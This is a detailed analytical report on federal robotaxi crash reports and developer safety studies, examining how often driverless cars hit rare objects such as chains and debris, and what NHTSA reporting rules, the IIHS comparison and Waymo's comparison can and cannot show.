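That denominator includes hundreds of crashes in which someone else hit a stationary robotaxi. An alternative denominator includes only crashes in which the driverless car struck something. Wiacek counts 6 of these among the rear-end crashes, 8 among same-direction sideswipes and 5 among backing crashes. Together with the 106 forward impacts, they total 125 crashes, of which the 56 make up 45 percent.

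Both percentages depend on which objects count as unusual.

| Objects included | Driverless crashes | Share of all 1,033 | Share of the 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, chains, cables and ropes | 31 | 3.0% | 25% |
| The same, plus undercarriage contacts and gate arms | 56 | 5.4% | 45% |
| Every stationary or miscellaneous object | 88 | 8.5% | 70% |

The smallest count best fits the meaning of "rare object", because speed bumps and gate arms are not rare. Even that count includes some cardboard. The largest count would be right only if every speed bump and all 32 unlisted objects were rare, and the gate reader box makes that doubtful.

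The 45 percent figure is best read as the top of a range, because the 125 crashes it is based on are probably an undercount. They leave out 182 driverless crashes in which the vehicles were crossing, turning or coming from opposite directions, or in which the automated car left the road. The presentations don't identify the striking party in these crashes. If it was the automated car in all 182, the 56 would be only 18 percent of the crashes in which it hit something. Adding another 63 driverless crashes coded "other" or "unknown" would lower the share to 15 percent.

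The count of 125 also depends on analysts having correctly identified who hit whom. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the crash narratives and compared its answers with the recorded contact areas. In 26 crashes the contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking party, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the narratives, which the operators write. NHTSA's analysts used the damage entries as well as the text, so they probably made fewer such errors, but they could still have misclassified a few crashes in which the automated car was the striking party.

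The 125 cases in which the car hit something include every forward impact. The distinction between hitting and being hit is not always clear, though, because the gate arm in Los Angeles hit the car while the car was moving.

These shares also weight every contact equally, so a Waymo that touched a hanging chain in Tempe at 2 mph, as the company reported to NHTSA in November 2023, counts as much as a collision at 40 mph. Stricter rules exclude most of the contacts with objects. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents from July 2021 through 2024 and judged that 76 were not crashes, including cases where a car ran over small debris or a gate arm struck it. They also excluded incidents off public roads, such as those in parking garages. Of the 736 remaining crashes with usable narratives, 9 (1.2 percent) were collisions with fixed objects.

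Jang gets a similarly low number from the companies' coded entries. Of 2,653 incidents on public roads through August 2026, 59 (2.2 percent) listed a fixed object, pole or tree as the thing hit. This method can miss debris. Waymo entered the small round object in Chandler as "Other, see Narrative", so a count of fixed objects would not include it.

Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting an object, also make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Jang estimates that the single-vehicle share of driverless cars' more serious crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for police-reported human crashes. This estimate compares shares of crashes, not crashes per mile, so it doesn't show how often either kind of driver hits an object.

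### Hitting an object is not the same as missing it

None of these counts is a count of perception failures. For the small round object in Chandler, there are at least three possibilities:

- The system never detected it.
- The system detected it and wrongly judged that the car could drive over it safely.
- The system judged it correctly but chose a bump over hard braking at 44 mph.

The first two would be perception failures, while the third would be a planning decision, possibly a sensible one. In its narrative, Waymo reported only that the car "made contact" with the object and sustained damage, which fits all three.

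Some reports suggest whether the vehicle detected the object before contact. In November 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta "slowed and maneuvered to the left" before touching a fallen utility line, the company told NHTSA. The car had clearly detected something, but it may have misjudged where the line hung or how much room it needed. Waymo used the same phrase to NHTSA about a fallen line in San Francisco in April 2026.

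Waymo mentioned no such reaction in its reports to NHTSA on two other San Francisco cases. One car hit a line across both lanes at 14 mph, according to a February 2025 report, and another hit a line at 25 mph that December. These look more like missed objects, but the narratives are short, and leaving out braking doesn't mean the car didn't brake. Only the Atlanta and April reports give any positive evidence about what the system did. Someone counting crashes by object would put all four cases in the same group.

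Animals raise the same difficulty. Avride reported to NHTSA that in March 2026 one of its cars in Austin approached a duck lying in the road, went straight ahead and killed it. It is unclear from the report whether the software had detected the duck. The case of a Waymo that killed a small dog in San Francisco is clearer. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, Waymo said the system had correctly identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it. Waymo gave this explanation separately from the narrative in its crash report.

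Unlike most companies, May Mobility gives reasons for crashes in its narratives. Besides the case of the nonexistent pedestrian, it told NHTSA about a turn in December 2025 in which the planner chose a path and then predicted that the vehicle was likely to hit the curb. In a report the month before, it blamed a human operator who had pressed the accelerator and driven into a curb, and said it had found no error by the automated system in a simulation.

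These explanations cover a false detection, a planning error and a human error, but no rare object that the system missed. They come from a company with a small fleet and all date from after the period the NHTSA presentations cover, so they can't be used to divide the 56 crashes by cause. They do show that a company can state a cause in a few sentences.

Collisions with stationary or miscellaneous objects in which the car failed to perceive a rare object could account for anywhere from zero to 8.5 percent of driverless crashes. The lower limit is zero because the counts don't establish that the car missed or misjudged an object in any of these collisions. The upper limit is the share of crashes in which the car drove into any stationary or miscellaneous object. This range leaves out rare objects that the analysts would have coded differently, such as the towed pickup in Phoenix, which would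 probably count as another vehicle.

### How often anyone was hurt

Each federal report has an entry for the worst injury, so researchers can compare injuries by the type of object hit. Neither NHTSA presentation makes this comparison. Researchers would also have to read the narratives, because the coded entries don't show which crashes marked "Other" involved debris.

An NHTSA investigation of Waymo offers a partial substitute because it mainly concerned crashes in which the Waymo was the only party, along with possible traffic violations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the investigation, lists 17 crashes and no injuries. By the time the agency closed the investigation, it had 109 crash reports, and one crash (slightly under 1 percent) had caused an injury, according to the news report *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

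Among the 736 crashes of all types that Teoh and colleagues kept, 75 (10 percent) caused at least a minor injury, and the severity was unknown in another 20. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because Teoh and colleagues removed many trivial contacts, which raises their injury share, and their sample covers several companies. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. A chain has no occupants, many of these contacts happen at walking pace, and Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers.

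Comparing crash types within the IIHS sample supports the same conclusion, though with very few cases. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 2 of the 9 fixed-object crashes to the police, compared with 26 of the 36 crashes in which one vehicle hit the side of another at roughly a right angle.

Hitting an object can still lead to a more serious incident. Espeland quotes a report in which debris lodged in a car's front wheel well. The car kept driving, and the debris caught fire.

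## What federal crash reports leave out

The form that companies fill in under NHTSA's Standing General Order covers the circumstances of the crash, the damage, the airbags and any injuries. It has no entry for the cause, or for whether the system had detected what the car hit. A company can explain the cause in the narrative at the end, as May Mobility does, but it doesn't have to.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists possible safety problems with automated cars, including problems with the sensors and other technology that identify and classify objects, and with the software that decides how to respond. This is close to the distinction between perception and planning, but NHTSA didn't include it in its crash report form.

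Companies also file early. They must report a crash whether or not they have verified the facts, and NHTSA doesn't require them to look for further details. Until June 2025, a company that later learned something materially new had to update any earlier report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires these updates only for the more serious crashes. If a car has a minor contact with a chain, for example, and engineers discover after filing that the lidar returned no points from the chain, the company no longer has to add this to its report. It must still tell NHTSA if it concludes that the car has a safety defect.

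### How the thresholds changed

Since 2021, NHTSA's standing general order has defined a crash as a physical impact with a road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The first versions required companies to report every such crash of an automated car on a public road, however slight the damage. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies more time to report some crashes but still covered crashes with any amount of damage.

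The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for crashes with no serious consequences such as a hospital visit or a tow. Companies must still report crashes below that threshold if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

The table applies these rules to invented events. In each, the system is on, nobody is hurt and no vehicle needs a tow. The last column shows the effect of a change carmakers proposed in 2026.

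| Event | Reportable before June 2025 | Reportable since | Under the carmakers' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi touches a chain, no damage | No | No | No |
| Robotaxi hits a chain or debris, $300 damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another car bumps a parked robotaxi, $300 damage | Yes | No | No |
| Another car bumps a parked robotaxi, $3,000 damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotaxi brakes just short of a chain | No | No | No |

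The current rules cover low-damage collisions with chains and debris but exclude many in which someone else hit the robotaxi. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency explains that it wanted to filter out incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car.

As a result, the share of crashes that involve unusual objects should have risen in mid-2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before. In the earlier data, debris, undercarriage contacts, chains and gate arms accounted for 56 of 1,033 driverless crashes, or 5.4 percent. If the new threshold had removed 300 light bumps by other vehicles (a hypothetical number) from the earlier data, the same 56 crashes would have been 7.6 percent of the total. Comparisons of the two periods need to correct for the change in threshold.

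The real effect may be smaller because automated cars are expensive to repair. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026) point out that a fender bender can easily cost more than $1,000 when a car carries so many sensors.

### The 2026 renewal

The Alliance, a trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, wrote those comments because NHTSA needed the White House's Office of Management and Budget to renew its approval to collect the reports. NHTSA received 14 comments and decided in May 2026 to request approval for three more years without changing the order. It also plans to write the order into regulation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated vehicles a year and spend about two hours on each report.

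IIHS (2026) supported collecting the crash reports but described the data as hard to use. Its researchers had to discard 25 percent of the records they examined because the incident wasn't on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. They judged 78 percent of the remaining crashes to be less severe than what people typically report to the police. IIHS wants NHTSA to bring its reporting criteria closer to the severity of police-reported crashes, and to have companies enter a standard crash type and describe damage more precisely than "minor damage".

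The Alliance objected to continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to drop crashes with less than $1,000 in damage and to count only crashes in which the system was on during the five seconds before the crash, instead of 30.

The Alliance and IIHS both have reasonable grounds for wanting fewer minor crashes in the data, but either group's proposed change could remove most of the evidence about rare objects. A car that touches a chain at walking pace rarely does enough damage for anyone to call the police. The Alliance's proposal would remove many of these contacts from the data, so rare objects would appear to account for a smaller share of crashes. IIHS did suggest a shorter reporting procedure for less severe crashes if NHTSA wants them for defect investigations, which would preserve at least some of the evidence. Neither group asked for the reports to include an entry for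 the cause.

### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents

Researchers who use the reports also have to decide what to leave out. Jang documents these decisions in detail in a November 2026 study comparing the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven vehicles. This comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All filings, 2021 to August 2026 | 3,773 |
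| Keep the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep reports that verify the automated system was on | 3,253 |
| Leave out parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports about the same incident | 2,668 |
| Leave out incidents whose narrative indicates no crash, private property, or a system that was off at impact | 2,450 |

Two of these steps could remove collisions with unusual objects. Jang left out 222 filings from parking lots, where chains and gate arms are common at the entrances. In the last step, Jang used a language model to classify incidents as crashes or non-crashes based on their narratives. The instructions gave "a suspected contact that proved to be road debris or a pothole" as an example of a non-crash. The model classified 38 incidents as non-crashes, though it is unclear how many involved debris. Both exclusions make sense for a comparison with human crashes on public roads,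 but they lower the apparent share of rare objects.

The language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also assigned each incident to one of 11 crash types. Jang modeled the types on the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The data on human drivers end in 2024, so the comparison uses only the 828 incidents from 2021 through 2024, up to 576 of which involved driverless vehicles.

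Companies report much less severe crashes than the police do, so Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a serious crash. Some required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Others used the model to classify whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

Two differences held under every definition. Among driverless cars' crashes, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Jang also found that in serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one about eight times as often as the automated one ran into the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

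The low share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't establish that driverless cars seldom hit objects. That category includes cars that run off the road, which human drivers may do more often. The share will also be low if other drivers often run into stationary robotaxis.

Definitions of a serious crash also exclude most light contacts with chains and debris, which are the cases of interest here. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, with nobody aboard to injure. A definition based partly on injuries may therefore exclude some robotaxi crashes, such as hitting a pole, that would have counted with a person at the wheel. This could account for part of the difference in single-vehicle crashes.

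### How well the model read the narratives

Jang checked the model's answers against entries that companies had filled in separately and that were not given to the model. The model identified the crash type correctly in 74.4 percent of the 1,685 incidents that could be checked this way.

The model's errors don't explain the low share of single-vehicle crashes. The model found all 59 incidents in which the company reported hitting a fixed object, pole or tree, and it also put about 11 other incidents in the single-vehicle category. Correcting for this lowers the range from 0.19–0.56 to 0.16–0.48. However, the 59 incidents don't include contacts that companies entered as "Other, see Narrative", so the model may not find every crash involving debris.

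The model did much worse at identifying who hit whom. According to the recorded contact areas, the automated vehicle had struck another vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognized only 7. Jang had told it to rely only on the geometry of the contact and to ignore fault. Even so, it classified the automated vehicle as the striking party in only 4.1 percent of crashes, compared with 10.7 percent according to the contact areas. Jang attributes this gap to the companies' wording and used the contact areas for the rear-end comparison instead.

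Some of the 26 could be errors in the contact-area method. For example, if a car backs into a stopped robotaxi, the damage to the robotaxi's front might make it look as if the robotaxi had driven into the car. But such errors would have to be very common to explain 19 disagreements out of 26.

Relying on the narratives alone would exaggerate the share of rare objects among crashes in which a robotaxi hit something, because an analyst would overlook crashes in which the robotaxi hit another vehicle.

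Companies also leave facts out of their narratives. Jang found that at least 20 of 112 narratives didn't mention an airbag deployment that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form. At least 18 of 241 left out injuries, and at least 237 of 512 left out a police agency. A company could also leave out that the car had detected a cable and started to brake.

### Tow trucks, duplicates and differences between companies

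A tow is weaker evidence that a car was too damaged to drive when the car is a robotaxi. Jang counted 791 incidents in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated vehicle is usually standing still when the other hits it, so damage alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Fleet operators also retrieve cars that can't resume driving themselves, for instance because the impact misaligned a sensor.

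How tows are counted affects which crashes look serious. Of the 1,052 incidents that met Jang's broadest objective definition, 733 qualified only because of a tow. These could include a robotaxi that hit a chain and damaged a sensor, while a person whose car had similar damage might drive home. Counting every tow exaggerates the severity of collisions with objects, but counting only tows of the other vehicle understates it, because a collision with a chain or a pole involves no other vehicle to tow.

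The same problem weakens one IIHS proposal. IIHS asked NHTSA to mark which reports companies had filed under the faster deadline for serious crashes, since these are closer to what the police record. That group would still include many minor crashes, because it covers every crash in which an automated vehicle is towed away.

Duplicate reports can distort counts further. Before June 2025, the developer, the carmaker and the operator of a vehicle might each have to report the same crash. Jang found 149 groups of matching reports from the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev. Counting each report separately would give these crashes extra weight. That could raise or lower the apparent share of crashes involving rare objects, depending on what the cars in the duplicate reports had hit. The third amendment generally requires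 only one company to report each crash, unless another has materially different information.

Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the reports with "None" leaves 456 incidents from 2021 through 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, with Waymo accounting for 79 percent. Findings about what driverless cars hit therefore mostly describe Waymo, and they may not apply to a company that uses different sensors or drives on different streets.

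### Narratives that companies withhold

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three entries confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative matters most because it is the only place where a company would normally explain the cause. The company has to mark the words it considers confidential, and NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel decides on the request.

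IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from withholding entire narratives, which implies that some had done so. Neither organization names these companies. The public data files mark each redaction and list the reporting company, so anyone can count current redactions by company. Electrek's accounts of Tesla robotaxi crashes show that details of at least some are public, but they don't show whether Tesla withholds the narratives of others.

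In Jang's study, only 15 of 2,668 incidents had a narrative too short for the model to use. If this group includes all the narratives that companies withheld in full, fully withheld narratives account for less than 1 percent of incidents. The share could be higher if the standard redaction notice was long enough to be counted as a narrative. It also excludes narratives with only some words removed.

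Withholding a narrative is more likely to hide a rare object than an ordinary one. If a robotaxi hits a car, the coded entries still identify a car, but if it hits a loose cable that the company entered as "Other, see Narrative", only the narrative identifies the cable. Withheld narratives therefore lower the apparent share of rare objects.

### Failures that damage nothing

The order covers only impacts that cause damage or injury, or allegedly do. If a robotaxi fails to detect a plank and drives over it without causing damage or injury, the company has nothing to report. The same is true if the car fails to detect a ladder in the next lane, swerves around a mattress at the last moment, or stops for a harmless plastic bag and blocks the street. The order does cover crashes that an automated car contributed to without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly in front of another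 vehicle. But if the driver behind stops in time, the company doesn't have to report the braking.

These omissions could make the share of failures involving rare objects look higher or lower than it is. Many unusual objects on the road are light or low, so a car can often hit them without damage, whereas a collision with an undetected pedestrian or truck is much more likely to be reportable. This difference would make rare-object failures look less common than they are.

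Other road users can prevent crashes that a robotaxi's mistakes would otherwise cause. If the software wrongly predicts that an approaching car will yield, the other driver can brake, and the error never appears in the crash data. An object such as a chain can't move out of the way, so crash reports may undercount prediction errors even more than missed objects. That would make rare objects look more important than they are. The reports don't show which type of error is undercounted more.

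NHTSA declined requests to collect data on near misses and on collisions that the automated system avoided, because this would increase the burden on companies. California's new reports on hard braking will cover some of these events for test cars.

### Whether compliance data can answer the question

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often use regulatory reporting data to draw conclusions the data can't support. Its main concern is safety comparisons between companies. A company may report more crashes because it drives more miles, works in harder traffic or has better equipment for detecting minor contacts. The number of reports isn't a direct measure of how well the system drives. Lin and colleagues want anyone making such a comparison to state in advance what the data measure, how much driving they cover and under what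 conditions, and who recorded them.

Missing mileage data matters less for the question of rare objects, because calculating their share of crashes doesn't require mileage. Jang could therefore include companies that don't publish it. But the reports still record what a car hit rather than what its system failed to perceive, and the company that built the system usually writes the only account of the event. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't solve either problem.

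The Alliance also argues that the data are not good enough for valid statistical comparison or sound policy judgments, and that this is a reason to collect less. IIHS found many of the same flaws but asked for better data, including monthly mileage by location. Since no other national system requires companies to report these crashes, fixing the reporting form seems more useful than collecting less data.

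NHTSA defends the reports as an early-warning mechanism, meant to reveal patterns that may point to a defect and to identify crashes that need a closer look. It says it never designed the order to measure safety. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to this oversight. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies, also supported a three-year extension.

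For investigations, this is a good answer to the critics. If robotaxis keep driving into chains, an investigator can ask the company for its logs without knowing what share of all crashes involve chains. NHTSA did much the same in 2024, when it asked Waymo for the causes of its collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Such requests can produce the causal information missing from the crash form, but only for patterns NHTSA notices and decides to pursue. The agency also relies on consumer complaints and news reports, which can alert it to failures that involved no crash.

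## Developers' safety analyses and an independent check

Federal crash reports show what a robotaxi hit but not how far it had driven, so they can't establish whether robotaxis hit objects more often than people do. Waymo publishes its own driverless mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. The latest figures on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. In July 2026, IIHS researchers published their own comparison, using a different method on an earlier part of Waymo's record.

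### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to human data from the areas where its cars drive most.

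The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Results from city streets may not apply to rare objects on freeways, since a ladder in the lane is more dangerous at 65 mph than at 25.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with a robotaxi's. Because a collision between two human drivers counts twice in the benchmark and a car hitting a tree counts once, single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of Waymo's benchmark than of a police department's list of crashes.

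The four outcome levels are any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, an airbag deployment in the Waymo itself, and a serious injury or death. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police, so 68 reported crashes count as 100. It makes no such adjustment for the other outcomes.

Waymo also sorts the crashes into eleven types. Five involve two moving vehicles: intersection, front-to-rear, lateral, opposite-direction and backing crashes. The rest are pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle, secondary and single-vehicle crashes, plus a group for all others.

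### Two injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo first published results for all eleven crash types in a 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million miles. According to Jang's summary, intersection crashes fell the most, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer than for human drivers. Waymo's data now cover almost five times as many miles. In the table below, "human" means the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

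| Crash type | Injury crashes, human | Injury crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, human | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Head-on | not listed | not listed | 13 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | not listed | not listed |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | not listed | not listed |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | not listed | not listed |
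| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 182 injury crashes. The types listed add up to 167, and the remaining 15 or so are presumably head-on and backing crashes. The airbag column adds up to 79, which matches the overall airbag-crash rate.

Single-vehicle crashes are the type most likely to involve hitting debris, a chain or a barrier. Two of Waymo's caused an injury, about 1 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 7 percent for the human benchmark. Chance alone can't explain the difference, even though the count is small. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate is probably at least 90 percent below the human rate. Waymo had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, and the same calculation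 puts that rate at least 93 percent below the human one.

The adjustment for unreported crashes doesn't explain the difference either. Without it, the number of human crashes would fall from 72 to about 49, and Waymo's 2 would still be 96 percent fewer.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury column because they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag results are similar, which is a good reply for hard impacts. Even if half of the single-vehicle crashes that could have injured someone involved an empty car, the count would rise only from 2 to 4.

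Neither column includes many light contacts. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, not counting crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Most contacts with chains, cardboard and cords probably fall below that threshold, because such light objects barely slow a car.

### How IIHS checked the rates

Teoh and colleagues judged each crash from the narrative in its federal report rather than from Waymo's outcome levels. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If two of the three researchers agreed, their answer stood. If no two agreed, all three discussed the case to settle it.

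Of the 736 crashes they kept, they answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79. They counted both groups, 22 percent of the total, as police-reportable. Their judgments fit the companies' separate entries on police involvement, which showed some involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the rest.

Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways. In the next table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo and human drivers crashed at the same rate.

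| Crashes with a driverless Waymo, 2021–2024 | Number | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| The Waymo rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Fixed object | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.09 |
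| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The two rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, highlights the finding that Waymos had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. "Single-vehicle" refers to the number of vehicles in the crash, so the figure is not specific to collisions with objects. It seems to include crashes in which a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Of all 736 crashes, 61 involved one vehicle, 9 were collisions with fixed objects and 27 were of other or unknown types. At least 25 of the 61 must therefore have been something else, most likely collisions with people on foot, on bicycles or on scooters.

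Waymo puts pedestrians and cyclists in separate groups, so its 97 percent reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes and IIHS's 85 percent cover different sets of crashes. The closest match in the IIHS study is the fixed-object row, which has one crash, compared with about six or seven expected for average human drivers over the same distance. With only one crash, the interval runs from almost zero to slightly above the human rate. The IIHS study therefore confirms the overall reduction well but provides little evidence about collisions with objects.

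### Who caused the crash, and what else was in it

Teoh and colleagues also used the narratives to judge whether the automated vehicle was the "primary contributor" to each crash, but they published no detailed rule for deciding. For the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, they answered "yes" for 5, "maybe" for 5 and "no" for 54. If they were right, Waymo's errors of all kinds were the main cause of at most 16 percent of its police-reportable crashes.

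Excluding crashes that someone else mainly caused gives a better denominator for comparing rare objects with other sources of failure. That leaves only 10 crashes for driverless Waymos, and the study doesn't break them down by type. It does give a breakdown for all companies combined, including crashes with a safety driver in the car. In this combined group, the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 23 of the 159 police-reportable crashes.

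| Type of crash | Crashes the automated vehicle mainly caused, or may have |
|---|---|
| With another motor vehicle | 14 (61%) |
| With a cyclist, pedestrian or micromobility user | 6 (26%) |
| With a fixed object | 2 (9%) |
| Other or unknown | 1 (4%) |

Ordinary road users were involved in 20 of the 23. This is some of the best public evidence that automated vehicles' more serious failures mostly involve other traffic rather than strange objects. But the sample is small, so the true share for fixed objects could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 percent. The category also doesn't separate rare objects from common ones, since a fixed object may be a utility pole or a curb.

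A rare object may be the cause of a crash even when another car is involved. The automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in only 3 of the 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes, but the researchers judged it a primary or possible primary contributor in 7. It may therefore have been mainly responsible for at least 4 crashes in which it didn't hit the vehicle ahead. It may have braked hard for a harmless object, for example, or wrongly predicted what a pedestrian on the sidewalk would do.

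### What the tables allow for rare objects

These records give an upper limit on the number of serious crashes in which a Waymo directly hit a rare object. The lower figure in each row below counts only crashes labeled single-vehicle or fixed-object. The higher figure adds every crash in the "other" group, which might include collisions with debris in the road.

| Driverless Waymo crashes | Total | Labeled single-vehicle or fixed-object | With "other" crashes added |
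|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes through June 2026 | about 182 | 2 (1.1%) | 5 (2.7%) |
| Airbag crashes through June 2026 | 79 | 0 | 2 (2.5%) |
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | 64 | 1 (1.6%) | 4 (6.3%) |

The lower bound is zero in all three rows because these labels also cover ordinary objects. According to Waymo, police data count even legally parked cars as fixed objects, so the few remaining collisions could include one with a parked car.

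Debris, undercarriage contacts, chains and gate arms accounted for 5.4 percent of all driverless crashes in the NHTSA analysts' count. Direct collisions with objects of every kind accounted for at most half that share of injury crashes. Unusual objects seem to cause many small incidents and few serious ones, at least at city speeds. The gap would be smaller if the cars had always carried passengers. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 police-reportable driverless Waymo crashes involved an empty car, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage. Of the 33 crashes with people aboard, 18 caused only property damage.

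Rare objects could also contribute to crashes in which the car hit something else or was hit. The largest group is the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo's table doesn't separate those in which its car was behind. IIHS judged the automated car to be the primary or possible primary contributor in 13 percent of reportable rear-end crashes across all companies. If the same rate applied to Waymo's 88, it would give about 12 crashes. If a misjudged rare object caused every one of them, which is very unlikely, the ceiling for injury crashes would rise from 2.7 to roughly 9 percent. This figure is rough because the IIHS rate covers several companies and a different severity level.

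Secondary crashes could include a few more cases caused by unusual objects. Waymo's safety page doesn't define the term in detail, but it presumably covers collisions that follow from an earlier crash or evasive maneuver. For example, a robotaxi could swerve around a mattress and hit a van without touching the mattress. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even when someone alleges that the car contributed. It would therefore omit a crash in which the robotaxi's swerve made the van hit a wall.

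Waymo's low crash rates also reflect human help, not just the software. Its cars can ask a remote worker for information in challenging or uncommon situations, which is when they are most likely to meet something strange. If a car can't identify an object but stops and asks for help, crash tables won't include that recognition failure.

Waymo argues that its fleet drives enough to encounter challenging situations regularly, so its crash rates would be much higher if the system couldn't handle them. Its examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. The argument works well for these situations because they are common and dangerous, but less well for chains and cords, since a system could fail at those fairly often without much effect on the injury rate.

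### Waymo's list of contributing factors

Waymo researchers have also published a scheme for sorting crashes and near-crashes by contributing factor, which might seem a natural place to record that a car failed to detect something. The scheme, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, has five layers:

- the conflict partners, meaning the two road users or things that came into conflict;
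- the conflict group, such as front-to-rear or crossing road;
- the perspective, which describes each party's maneuver in more detail;
- the role, which is "initiator" for whoever first did something surprising and "responder" for whoever had to react;
- the contributing factors.

The first layer does not distinguish rare objects from ordinary ones. A single class of partner covers the road surface, parked vehicles and all inanimate objects, moving or not, so a sofa on the freeway is in the same class as a parked car. Animals have their own class.

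The ten groups of contributing factors are limited visibility, change in intent, reaction to a prior event, small margins, failure to act, motion plan failure, uncertain path plan, impaired state, reckless state and inattention. The names that sound like parts of an automated system describe behavior an outsider could see. "Motion plan failure", for example, covers falling, slipping and losing control. "Uncertain path plan" covers places such as construction zones where any road user would have trouble choosing a path.

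Kusano and colleagues chose observable factors because investigators can rarely establish what a driver was thinking. Each factor must be a necessary part of what led to the conflict, but it need not be enough to cause it alone. A crash can therefore have several factors, as in Waymo's explanation of the utility pole collision. But the method does not separate perception from planning. The researchers note that an automated car that fails to recognize an object and reacts late looks, from outside, like a car with a distracted driver.

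The scheme is hard to apply to a car that drives into a chain. "Limited visibility" fits if something blocked the view or it was dark, but not if the chain was too thin for the lidar to detect. "Failure to act" refers to changes in other road users' motion or in traffic signals, so it doesn't cover a chain. "Inattention" means looking the wrong way, which the researchers say may not apply to a system that monitors several directions at once. If a robotaxi brakes for an object that isn't there, "change in intent" would probably fit best, but the same label would apply to a person who brakes suddenly after missing a turn.

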